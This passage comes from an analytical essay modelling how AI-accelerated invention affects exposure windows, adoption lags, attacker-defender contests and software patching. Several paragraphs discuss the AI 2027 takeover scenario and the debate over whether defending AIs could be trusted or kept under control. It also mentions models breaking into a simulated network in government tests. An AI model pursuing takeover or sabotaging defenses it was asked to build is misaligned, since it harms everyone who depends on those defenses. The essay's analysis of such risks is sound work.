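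A 95 percent threshold solves this problem only if no more than five operators refuse to adopt. With no refusers, it cuts the average wait from 10.4 years to 5.8. With three, the average wait is 7.3 years. With five, all the others must adopt, and the wait averages 10.3 years, almost as long as under the strict rule with no refusers. A planner who relies on a threshold therefore needs to know how many operators will never adopt, as well as how quickly the rest will.

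### The exposure window

A defense that takes ten years to spread is good enough if the attack is twenty years away. The exposure window is the time from an attack becoming available to the defense taking effect, and it is negative if the defense takes effect first.

A simple illustrative model, constructed for this comparison rather than taken from the literature, shows how compression changes it. Let D be the number of years from now until researchers would invent the defense at the usual pace, and A the number until someone would invent the attack. L is the adoption lag, the time from the defense being invented to its being in place widely enough to protect. AI speeds up invention by a factor of k and adoption by a factor of m. The attack then becomes available in year A/k, and the defense takes effect in year D/k + L/m. The exposure window G is the difference:

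G = (D − A)/k + L/m

The inputs below are invented, not forecasts. The weakest-link defense has the 10.4-year lag of the 100 operators. The best-shot defenses have a lag of 0.5 years, the time allowed for a single provider to build and release a working version. AI does not speed up adoption in any case, so m = 1.

| Defense | D | A | L | G without compression (k = 1) | G with tenfold compression (k = 10) |
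|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, invented before the attack | 15 | 20 | 10.4 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Best shot, invented before the attack | 15 | 20 | 0.5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Best shot, invented after the attack | 25 | 20 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

At the usual pace, researchers invent the weakest-link defense in year 15, the attack appears in year 20, and the last operator finishes adopting the defense in year 25.4. Tenfold compression moves the defense to year 1.5 and the attack to year 2, which cuts the head start from five years to six months. All operators would have to adopt the defense within that head start to be ready for the attack, but adoption still takes 10.4 years, so the last operator finishes in year 11.9.

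At the usual pace, the best-shot defense with a head start is ready 4.5 years before the attack appears. With compression, it is ready only on the day the attack appears, with no margin for a mistake. Compression helps when the best-shot defense is invented after the attack, because it cuts the wait from five years to six months.

With m fixed, compression thus hurts defenses that relied on a head start and helps those that researchers would have invented late. Which effect occurs depends on the order of invention, not on the aggregation rule. A weakest-link defense invented in year 25 would also benefit, with its window falling from 15.4 years to 10.9. The rule matters because it largely determines L. As k grows, invention becomes nearly instantaneous and every exposure window approaches L/m, the time that adoption takes.

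### When operators, research or attackers behave differently

In the formula, adoption starts as soon as the defense exists, but people often wait until the danger appears. In an online discussion of whether defensive AI would stay ahead of destructive AI, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis. He added that even the Covid-19 pandemic had not led governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous.

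Two examples do not establish a rule, but such behavior would change the result. If the 100 operators do nothing until the attack exists, the window is 10.4 years with or without compression. Compression harms only those who would have used the head start.

The formula also applies the same k to the defense and the attack. In the Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse defend their forecast of a century of progress in a decade by noting that overall progress is an average. It could reach that pace with no advance in medicine if other fields advanced enough. This is a reasonable argument for the forecast, but it means we can infer little about any particular invention from a high average.

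Suppose research on the attack speeds up tenfold, while the defense, which needs slow experiments, speeds up only threefold. The attack now arrives in year 2, and the defense is invented in year 5 instead of year 15. The best-shot defense that would have been ready on the day of the attack now has an exposure window of 3.5 years. It would need a speed-up of more than 7.5-fold to be invented before the attack.

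Attackers may also face delays. An attack that requires factories, vehicles or large stocks of equipment takes time to roll out, which shortens the window. If the attacker needs 3 years, the 9.9-year window for the weakest-link defense falls to 6.9 years. The window does not shorten for an attack that one person can carry out with existing equipment.

### Whether AI speeds up adoption

So far m has been 1, but the result is sensitive to it. At m = 2, the last of the 100 operators finishes after 5.2 years, and the exposure window for the weakest-link defense under tenfold compression falls from 9.9 years to 4.7, which is shorter than the 5.4 years without AI. In this example, adoption has to become only about 1.8 times as fast to cancel the harm from a tenfold speed-up in invention.

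Closing the window completely is much harder. After compression, the defense has a head start of only six months, so the last operator would have to finish adopting it within that time, which requires adoption to be about 21 times as fast. Speeding up adoption and invention by the same factor shortens any window but does not make a late defense arrive in time. If both speed up tenfold, the window is about six and a half months, a tenth of its original length.

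Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argues for a high m in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

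The argument is strong as a point about consistency. A forecaster who assumes that robots can rebuild the physical world within a few years should not also assume that fitting an air filter will take as long as it does today. But the argument supports a high m only in a world that already has such robots, and Buterin agrees that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic to deploy quickly in the present world. He also calls universal adoption of defenses against manipulation a very difficult goal, and suggests that equipping the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions may be enough. With 10 operators instead of 100, the last would finish after an average of 5.9 years instead of 10.4.

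Adoption requires consent as well as production capacity. An AI with enough robots could fit a filter in every building whose owner allowed it, but a weakest-link defense would still depend on the owners who refused.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepted that a friendly AI working with a technology company could prepare and deploy countermeasures quickly enough against any particular form of attack. But he doubted that the friendly AI would be close enough to the leader, and feared that it would lose if it were six months behind. At k = 10, six months equals five years of research at the usual pace.

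Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, replied that six months might not matter much, because large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build and an AI takeover would also take years. In the model's terms, he assumes a long rollout time for the attacker. Abram Demski raised a different objection. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so the defenders would be relying on their attackers to invent and build the defenses, and the AIs could do this badly.

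These disagreements are more about who controls the AI and what the attacker needs to build than about how fast machines could install equipment. They considerably weaken Buterin's main point if one AI is dominant, but not if there are several comparably capable AIs under different control. They also have little bearing on the years before AI can build and install things by itself.

### Trials, factories and law

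For those earlier years, the record of deployment is more informative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how widely deployment speed varies across sectors. Coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Healthcare AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. Some experts expect visible productivity gains to speed up deployment, while others think that organizations and regulators need years to adapt, however capable the technology is.

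Legal procedure can impose a minimum delay even in an emergency. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider emergency authorization of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the final-stage trial results were announced. In the Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one possible reason was the agency's obligation to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. If research ran ten times as fast, 15 days of notice would cover as much research as 150 days do now.

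They also mention treaties and new institutions, which can take years to negotiate, and training the people who will have to make decisions. Superintelligent advisers might not shorten these processes much, because people would still have to agree, vote or learn.

A small fixed delay limits the benefit of speeding up everything else. Suppose 3 of the 10.4 years go to approval and training that AI cannot shorten, and AI makes the remaining 7.4 years of work ten times as fast. The adoption lag falls to 3.7 years, so m = 2.8. Even if AI reduced the other work to nothing, m could not exceed 3.5.

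But some of today's delays may shrink. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that when experiments are the scarce resource, it becomes worthwhile to use vast amounts of AI labor to design them well and analyze the results. Simulations could replace some experiments, and people and later robots could run others in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that once AI and robots can replace almost all skilled labor, factories will build more factories, with industrial output doubling every few years or even every few months. Physical defensive equipment would then spread much faster.

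MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advances in research to drive progress in robotics, and they expect industrial growth to start gradually because people would have to help build the first capable robots. If they are right, then for physical defenses k rises first and m catches up later. The most dangerous period would be the interval between the two, when laboratories already produce inventions at the new pace but installers still work at the old one. Legislatures can shorten their own part of the lag by changing notice periods and approval rules in advance, which requires no new technology.

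### How AI spreads through firms

The spread of AI through ordinary firms gives some indirect evidence about m. It shows how quickly organizations adopt software they expect to profit from, and which of them could use AI to speed up the adoption of other things.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a US Census Bureau survey, that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, with 22 percent expected six months later. At that rate, about one in twenty of the remaining firms adopts every half-year, so a firm without AI waits about ten years on average. This figure only puts the survey result in the model's terms, and actual waits may differ because adoption may accelerate and some firms have little use for AI. Still, it suggests that the two-year average for the 100 operators is optimistic.

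Large firms are ahead in adopting AI. Firms using AI accounted for 32 percent of employment, so adoption would reach a threshold that counts workers before one that counts firms. But a weakest-link defense needs small firms as much as large ones. Adoption also varies widely by industry. By early May 2026 the national rate was 19.8 percent, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* (2026), but 39.7 percent in the information sector and about 14 percent in retail.

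The measured adoption rate depends on what counts as adoption. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that in late October 2025, 10 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in producing goods and services. In November the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, as the Federal Reserve (2026) describes in a note on adoption surveys. When the two series are joined, adoption appears to nearly double within a few months, largely because the wording changed.

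Other surveys found far higher rates of AI use. *Does AI Fail to Raise Productivity?* (@IT, 2026) summarizes a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of executives in four countries. In that survey, 78 percent of US firms used some form of AI, but 89 percent of firms across the four countries reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through its own training program, an unrepresentative group. Of these businesses, 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

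The same ambiguity would affect any defense. A firm that buys a security product but doesn't configure it counts as an adopter in a survey, but its neighbors are no safer. The adoption lag should therefore be measured to the point when the defense works, and surveys of purchases or first use will understate it.

The best evidence of rapid change comes from firms that already use AI. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analyzed account records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the workplace version of OpenAI's chatbot. The researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. The amount of text the product generated grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew nearly fourfold among firms that had adopted the product by June 2025, so those firms accounted for roughly half of the growth. US public companies that had adopted it were larger and more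 valuable than those that had not, and they spent more heavily on research.

More text does not mean more useful work or more protection, but the pattern suggests that the speed-up, m, will differ between operators and be greatest for those that were already quick. Suppose AI lets 90 of the 100 operators adopt a defense ten times as fast and leaves the other 10 unchanged. The average delay falls from 2 years to 0.38. The last operator still takes 5.9 years, down from 10.4, because the group has to wait for the 10 that AI did not help. If invention also becomes ten times as fast, the exposure window for the weakest-link defense is 5.4 years, the same as before AI sped up anything.

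The evidence from firms therefore supports some increase in m, but a figure based on the average or leading firm overstates the benefit for weakest-link defenses. For these defenses, the useful measurement would be how much faster the slowest tenth of operators becomes, which none of these surveys was designed to provide.

### Years of exposure or number of attacks

A shorter exposure window is safer only if attacks do not become proportionally more frequent. On Anarchia, storms come at the same rate however fast the islanders invent things, so halving the window halves the expected number of storms that reach an unprotected island. But human attackers may also speed up when invention does.

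Suppose serious attacks come at random, once every 20 years on average, and succeed whenever the defense is not yet in place. The table shows the chance of at least one successful attack during the exposure windows calculated above, with m = 1.

| Defense | No compression | Tenfold compression, attacks at the same rate | Tenfold compression, attacks ten times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, invented before the attack | 24% | 39% | 99% |
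| Best shot, invented before the attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best shot, invented after the attack | 24% | 5% | 39% |

For the best-shot defense invented after the attack, compression reduces the danger from 24 percent to 5 percent if the number of attacks per year stays the same, but raises it to 39 percent if attacks become ten times as frequent. The danger stays at 24 percent if attacks become 5.5 times as frequent, because compression shortens this window by the same factor. For the weakest-link defense, compression increases the danger whether or not attacks become more frequent.

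Which column applies depends on what limits the number of attacks. If skilled labor is the limit and AI can supply it, attempts could multiply as quickly as inventions do. If the limit is the number of people who want to cause a disaster, or of occasions such as elections, calendar time is the better guide. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe significantly for many years. That suggests more frequent danger, but it doesn't show how much of the danger would come from additional attempts.

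The number of successful attacks also depends on how attackers choose their targets. Suppose an attack already exists when the 100 operators begin to install the defense, and attackers try one operator a year, chosen at random. Over the 10.4 years until the last operator finishes, only about 2 of the roughly 10 attempts would hit an unprotected operator, because most operators adopt early. Attackers who could tell which operators were still unprotected would succeed every time.

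## Attackers who choose the weakest point

The sea around Anarchia presses on every dike at once, so it comes in over the lowest one. Human attackers have to decide where to strike and may choose badly, but they can concentrate everything on one spot, wait for a good moment and try again after a failure. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, quotes a letter from the Irish Republican Army, whose 1984 bomb in Brighton had narrowly missed the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher: "we have only to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always." Writers on computer security often make the same claim, that attackers need to succeed only once.

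### A contest over every site

Suppose a defender must hold all n sites, while an attacker needs to take only one. The side that commits more effort to a site wins it, and the defender wins ties. The defender's success follows the weakest-link rule because losing any site means defeat, while the attacker's follows the best-shot rule because it needs only its strongest attack, relative to the defense at that site, to succeed.

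Game theorists call contests in which two sides divide limited resources among several sites Colonel Blotto games. The defender has a budget X and the attacker a budget Y. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the probability that the defender holds every site when both sides play as well as they can:

- X/(2nY) if X is less than nY
- 1 − nY/(2X) if X is at least nY

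With 10 sites, a defender's budget of 50 and an attacker's budget of 1, this probability is 0.9. With 20 sites and the same budgets, it falls to 0.8, and the defender needs a budget of 100 to bring it back to 0.9.

*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) describes the strategies behind the formula. With 10 sites, the defender draws one random number between 0 and 10 and commits that much to every site, for an average total of 50. The attacker does nothing four times out of five. Otherwise it picks one site at random and commits a random amount between 0 and 10 there, so it commits 1 on average overall. When it attacks, it wins half the time because both sides draw from the same range. Its overall chance of success is therefore 10 percent.

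Both budgets in this model limit only average spending, which makes the mathematics much easier but also accounts for the attacker's entire 10 percent chance of success. If 50 and 1 were hard limits, the defender could put 5 on every site, and an attacker that could never spend more than 1 would always fail. Paarporn and Marden note that average and hard budgets give similar results in the ordinary Blotto game with ten or more sites, where each site counts separately. This is not true of the weakest-link version. The formula suits an attacker that can save up for a rare, heavy strike, but it overstates the chances of one that cannot.

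The model understates the risk to defenses that stay fixed. A defender can vary its patrols from day to day, but not its dikes. Suppose every site has a constant defense level of 5 and the attacker knows this. The attacker can save until it has slightly more than 5, then strike one time in five and win every strike, which raises the chance of a breach from 10 to 20 percent.

The model also has a single defender who treats all sites alike. Separate owners might put 5.5 on nine sites and 0.5 on the tenth, for the same total of 50. An attacker that can see these levels would win every time, even with a hard limit of 1. An operator that has not yet installed a defense is in the same position as the tenth site throughout its exposure window.

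However, a group that adds sites stays as safe as before if each new site adds as much to the budget as the existing ones did and someone coordinates the spending. For example, a defender with 10 sites and a budget of 50 spends an average of 5 per site, and the average is the same with 20 sites and a budget of 100. Growth weakens the group when a fixed budget has to cover more sites or when newcomers contribute less than the others.

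### Layers, attempts and relative speed

So far each site has had a single barrier. Most real targets have several, and an attack must get through all of them to succeed. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) studies one target with layered defenses under a very large number of attacks. Automated attacks such as computer worms usually all succeed or all fail against a given target, because they repeat the same technique. AI could make every attempt different, so that a million attempts would be a million separate chances to succeed.

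In the simplest version of the model, each of r layers fails against an attack with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts. The chance of at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − p^r)^N

With ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of five attacks gets through is about one in a thousand. Each additional layer stops 57 percent of the attacks that reach it, so seventeen more layers are enough to keep the risk at that level against five million attacks.

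In another version, the layers only delay intruders, who fail if the defender notices them before they get through. The outcome depends on relative speed, which Lohn calculates as the rate at which defenders detect an intruder multiplied by the time the intruder needs per layer. At a relative speed of 1, an intruder gets past a layer unnoticed about 37 percent of the time. The table uses Lohn's formula to show how many layers keep the chance of any breach below one in a thousand.

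| Attempts | Relative speed of the defense | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One million | 1 | 21 |
| One billion | 1 | 28 |
| One million | 0.5 | 42 |

If AI makes both sides a thousand times as fast, their relative speed stays the same and attackers only get more attempts, which seven more layers can offset. If AI doubles the speed of attackers but not defenders, the target needs twice as many layers. Lohn does not predict which way relative speed will move. Many steps in an attack are already as fast as the network allows, and phishing can't succeed until a person falls for it. Defenders can also deliberately slow attackers down by limiting transfers, locking accounts or requiring human approval for risky actions.

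In the last version, attackers learn, so a layer that an attacker has broken stays broken until the defender catches that attacker and repairs everything. Lohn considers 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, where breaking a layer takes 20 attempts on average and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being detected. He estimates a just under 5 percent chance of a breach, and says that doubling the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate would reduce it to about one in a hundred million.

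These figures are much too low because the formula assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts. Some need only a few, and among 100,000 attackers these lucky ones determine whether the defense fails. Each attempt is as likely to break the layer as to expose the attacker, so an attacker has a slightly better than even chance of passing each layer. About one campaign in 22,000 gets past all fifteen. On average, four or five of the 100,000 attackers would succeed, and at least one breach would be nearly certain. Under the same assumptions, bringing the risk of a breach below 5 percent takes 22 layers.

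Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after this correction, since three or four more layers offset a tenfold increase in attackers. The conclusion depends much more on the assumption that layers fail independently. If one attempt in 10,000 bypasses every layer at once, perhaps through a stolen administrator password, then 100,000 attempts will almost certainly include a successful one, no matter how many layers there are.

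### When both sides spend more

Under the Blotto formula, only the ratio of the budgets matters, so doubling both leaves the odds unchanged. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the level of spending matters too. In their models, when both sides increase their spending, attackers benefit if spending is low and defenders benefit once it is high.

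Their model of a ground invasion shows why. The front has ten points, each with room for at most one unit of troops per side, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker packs its forces into as few points as possible. If each side has 1 unit, 0.8 units break through. If each has 2, 1.2 units do. The number falls back to 0.8 with 4 units each and to zero with 5, because the defender then has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot fit more than one unit into any of them.

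The result comes from a limit on how much force can be concentrated at one site. The Blotto formula has no such limit, so an attacker can always concentrate more, whereas here the defender can eventually fill every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which is more than twice as useful when it covers the whole border as when it covers half. In 1940 the German army exploited the gap that France's Maginot Line left along the Belgian border. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have fared better if it and Germany had both spent twice as much.

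They apply the same reasoning to zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers know about but the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a program contains ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each find some of them at random. A flaw is useful to attackers only if the defenders have missed it. The middle column below follows from their formula. The last column, calculated from the same assumptions, gives the chance that attackers have found at least one flaw that the defenders missed.

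| Flaws each side finds | Average number only the attackers know | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

The average number of flaws that attackers have found and defenders have not falls steadily once each side finds more than half of the flaws. But an attacker who needs only one flaw is barely hindered until defenders find the last one. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win decisively if their tools ever find significant majorities of the flaws faster than new ones appear. This is right if damage depends on how many flaws attackers hold. If a single flaw is enough, defenders face a weakest-link task and must find every flaw, not just a large majority.

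But many attacks need more than one flaw. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked an Iranian nuclear facility, exploited four zero-days. In this example, an attacker who needs four flaws at once never has more than about a 10 percent chance, and has no chance once the defenders have found seven. The number of flaws an attack requires therefore strongly affects how good the defenders must be.

The outcome also depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Lohn (2025) gives an example in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a survey of arguments about cyber conflict. A strong defensive AI has blocked a million methods of attack, and a weaker offensive AI knows only a thousand. If those thousand are a random selection and the defensive AI has blocked 99.9 percent of all methods, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one still works. If the defensive AI finds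 everything the offensive AI does, none will work. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that attackers and defenders may find more of the same flaws when they use automated tools than when they search by hand, which would help defenders.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth on both sides of missile defense to keep helping the attacker, rather than eventually favoring the defender. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor hits 80 percent of the time, on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. The ship can fire only so many interceptors at once before they get in one another's way. Hirshleifer used missile interception as his example of a best-shot good, but his islanders faced only one missile. Against a salvo in which any missile could destroy the island, they would have to stop every one.

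### Separate losses and scarce attackers

A common objection to the weakest-link contest is that a breach often harms only the party breached. If burglars empty one shop, the shop next door still has its stock. Paarporn and Marden also give the result for a contest in which the defender keeps the value of each site it holds. With a budget of 50 against the attacker's 1, the defender keeps 99 percent of the total value on average, whether there are 10 sites or 1,000. With n sites, the weakest-link condition makes the attacker as dangerous as if its budget were n times as large. Applying that condition to a thousand firms whose losses stay separate would greatly exaggerate the danger to them.

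Some losses do spread. Lohn points to flaws such as Heartbleed and Log4j, in code that much of the internet relied on, and to suppliers whose failure can cripple the businesses that depend on them. The weakest-link contest fits sites like these, and the ordinary Blotto game fits the rest better.

Spare routes can also increase the number of successes an attacker needs. Paarporn and Marden describe a network in which a message can travel along any of several paths. If there are three separate paths with four relays each, the attacker must take at least one relay on every path, which requires at least three successes. The defender still has to hold all four relays on one path, but can lose the other two paths entirely.

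Another objection is that attackers are scarce. Lohn notes that almost everyone with a computer is a defender, while relatively few people attack. Defenders can share what they learn, so an attack technique that one of them discovers may soon stop working against the others. Attackers also risk arrest or retaliation. In the Blotto formula, halving the attacker's budget has the same effect as doubling the defender's, so by cutting attackers' budgets the police can contribute as much as the people who guard the sites.

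The scarcity of attackers is less reassuring if AI lets each one launch many more attempts or gives unskilled people the means to try. Fear of punishment deters some attackers, but it did not prevent WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread widely in 2017. Sandler argues that making suicide attacks less likely to succeed does not discourage the people who carry them out or the leaders who send them, and that governments therefore have to catch or kill the attackers.

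### Terrorists and the least protected country

The same contest occurs in terrorism. Sandler, who developed the weaker-link idea with Arce, describes terrorists probing airports around the world until they find one with poor security, then sending their best-trained squad there. The outcome depends on the weakest security any government provides and the strongest squad the terrorists have. A country with excellent airport security is still exposed, because its citizens fly home from other countries.

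Attackers who choose their targets also change each defender's incentives. On Anarchia a higher dike never harms a neighbor, but better security in one country can divert attacks to another. In Sandler's two-country example, additional protection is worth 6 to the country that buys it, but each country loses 4. The buyer's loss comes from paying for the protection and from more attacks on its citizens abroad, while the other country's loss comes from the diverted attacks. If one country acts alone, it gains 2 overall and the other loses 4. If both act, each loses 2 overall.

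Each country does better by buying protection, whatever the other does, so both buy it and end up worse off than if neither had. They spend too much because protection moves attacks elsewhere instead of preventing them, whereas the islanders in the earlier sections were likely to contribute too little. Sandler adds that sharing intelligence can make matters worse unless countries also coordinate their protection, because each then knows better which attacks to divert.

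Countries can also spend too little when the likely victims are foreigners. Sandler cites the Greek group 17 November, which often targeted foreigners. It carried out 146 attacks from 1973 and killed 22 people before police made their first arrests in 2002, after a bomb went off by accident.

A strike against the terrorists themselves creates different incentives because it protects every country they threaten. In Sandler's example, each strike is worth 4 to each of the two countries and costs the attacking country 6. Neither country strikes, although each would gain 2 if both did. A country that expects to be the main target may value a strike enough to carry one out anyway, as the United States did in Afghanistan in 2001, and the others can then free ride.

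US government figures in Sandler's paper are consistent with diversion. From 1998 to 2000, there was one international terrorist attack on US soil and 480 on American interests worldwide. The figures do not show how many of these attackers would otherwise have struck in the United States, since American embassies, businesses and travelers abroad may have been easier targets all along.

### More than one balance

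Every model so far describes one kind of attack on one kind of target. Some critics doubt that the idea of a single offense-defense balance makes sense. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann defended the concept by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, relative to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

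Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this approach but show that the ratio may not be constant. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a $1 million defense, $6 million may not be enough to overcome a $2 million defense. On their ten-point front, an attacker needs just over 0.4 units to break through somewhere against 2 defending units and just over 0.8 against 4, but no force is large enough against 5. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, which holds for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

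A defense against one attack can also make another easier. In an example from the blog The Course Correct, a country builds a wall to keep out an invading army. One of its neighbors has a stock of contagious biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The wall defends against the invasion, but it also removes much of the danger of the disease spreading back, which makes a biological attack more attractive.

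A shift toward defense does not always leave countries better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they need expensive arsenals to keep the peace and fight large wars when it fails. Wars are more likely when offense has a large advantage, but they tend to be shorter and cheaper. A technology that only partly offsets a large offensive advantage could therefore make both states worse off.

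Lohn agrees that a single offense-defense balance for all of cyber conflict is probably neither feasible nor useful. He thinks people can still ask how AI will shift particular parts of the balance, and work to move them toward defense. This leaves the models usable as long as users specify the attack, the target and how much each side is spending, but it doesn't establish whether a country is safe overall.

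An overall verdict requires combining several balances between offense and defense, which again raises the question of how to aggregate them. The Course Correct considers a country whose conflict with one neighbor favors defense by 3 to 1, while its conflict with another favors offense by 50 to 1. The geometric mean favors offense by about 4 to 1. But this average means little to an attacker who can choose between the two methods, since that attacker would use the one with the 50 to 1 advantage.

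## Software: one finder, many operators

One capable party can find a software flaw and write a patch for everyone who runs the program, but each operator has to install the patch on its own machines. Attackers who can choose among methods often exploit a flaw that already has a patch, because the operator they are attacking has not installed it.

### Finding the flaw and writing the patch

Finding a flaw is close to a best-shot good. Once one researcher has reported a flaw to the developer, another who finds it adds nothing. This applies to each codebase separately, since a thorough search of one database program does not protect the users of another. A program can also contain many flaws, so several researchers can usefully search it if they find different ones.

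Large technology companies do much of this searching. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes firms that look for flaws in other companies' software as well as their own. Google, for example, used AI to find a bug in the database engine SQLite that human reviewers had missed, in time to fix it before release. Software that a company wrote for its own use rarely gets such help, because few outsiders have the code or a reason to search it.

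The finder also has to report the flaw. The US National Security Agency knew about a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and warned Microsoft only after hackers had leaked the means of exploiting it. Until then, Windows users got no protection from a very capable finder.

AI can write patches too. Google and Meta have used language models to repair flaws found by automated testing. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest in which teams used AI to find and patch artificial flaws in open-source programs. But Murphy and Stone argue that writing patches faster will not help most operators much, because this stage is not the bottleneck. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws and normally gives developers 90 days to fix them before publishing them, says that developers met its deadline for 96.9 percent of the flaws it reported.

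The finding stage seems to have sped up considerably in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, cites defenders' reports of significant advances in using recent models to find software flaws, but gives no counts. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described two OpenAI models that broke into a simulated company network by routes its builders had not planted. Defenders could use the same ability to find such routes before attackers do. But success on one simulated network is weak evidence of how many flaws remain in the software people use.

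### Shared libraries and cloud services

Many programs reuse code from shared libraries. Heartbleed, discovered in 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that handles encrypted connections. The fix was simple, and operators of the affected web servers could install it quickly. But makers of industrial control systems and network equipment had built the same web servers into their products. Their customers had to wait for each maker to rebuild its software with the fix, test it and release an update. Murphy and Stone report that this took weeks, or never happened when the maker had gone out of business.

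One group of developers can therefore repair a library for everyone, but the repair may have to pass through vendors before it reaches operators. The delays add up, so if a vendor takes 30 days and its customer another 40, the customer is protected after 70. If the vendor no longer exists, the customer's diligence makes no difference.

A cloud service takes fewer steps to protect its customers because the provider installs the patch once for all of them. With a single installer, the minimum, the sum and the maximum are equal, so the aggregation rule no longer matters. Lohn notes that large technology companies already do much of the work of defending others in this way, while small organizations cannot afford large teams of their own. However, the customers come to depend on one supplier, and most still run software of their own that the provider does not patch.

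### How long operators take

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalog of flaws that attackers have already exploited, which operators have good reason to patch quickly. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* summarizes what the telecoms company Verizon found about these flaws in its annual breach report for the year to October 2025. Across more than 13,000 organizations, the median time to fully patch a flaw was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The organizations fully patched only 26 percent of the flaws, down from 38 percent.

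The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records covering four years. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) uses them to describe the slowest repairs. Qualys counts instances, so a single flaw can be counted many times across different systems. In 2025, 35 percent of instances remained open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent, or 47 million instances, had no near-term prospect of repair.

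Abbasi also reports a median of 9 days between detecting an instance and closing it. This is consistent with Verizon's median of 43 days because the two measure different things. One likely reason Verizon's is longer is that an organization has fully patched a flaw only when it has dealt with its last affected machine, which takes longer than dealing with a typical one.

The slow tail is much longer than it would be at the constant adoption rate in the earlier example of 100 operators. If the instances in Qualys's records had kept closing at the rate of the first four weeks, at most a few thousand would have been left after a year, instead of 47 million.

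Patching became slower even though organizations did more of it. Between 2024 and 2025, instances of the cataloged flaws grew by 78 percent, from 296 million to 527 million, while the number closed within 28 days grew by about 59 percent. Some of this growth may reflect more machines in Qualys's data, but Verizon found that the median organization had 16 of the flaws to patch, up from 11.

These figures suggest that the speed of adoption, m, depends partly on the speed of invention, k, though the model of exposure windows treated them as independent. Every flaw that someone finds creates work for all the operators who run the program, so faster finding can lengthen the queue and slow installation. By Verizon's median, m was about 0.74 from one year to the next. The catalog covers only flaws that attackers have used, so its growth reflects attackers' activity as well as finders'.

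Abbasi, whose company sells automated repair tools, concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and that organizations need such tools. In 2025, some organizations closed 64 million instances before CISA had listed the flaws in its catalog. That was 30 percent more than the year before, but the total grew faster, so the share closed early fell from 16.6 to 12.1 percent. According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches*, Verizon collected its data before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model whose cyber abilities shook the industry. The figures are therefore a baseline from before the latest models, and operators may since have sped up or fallen further behind.

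### Trailing-edge organizations

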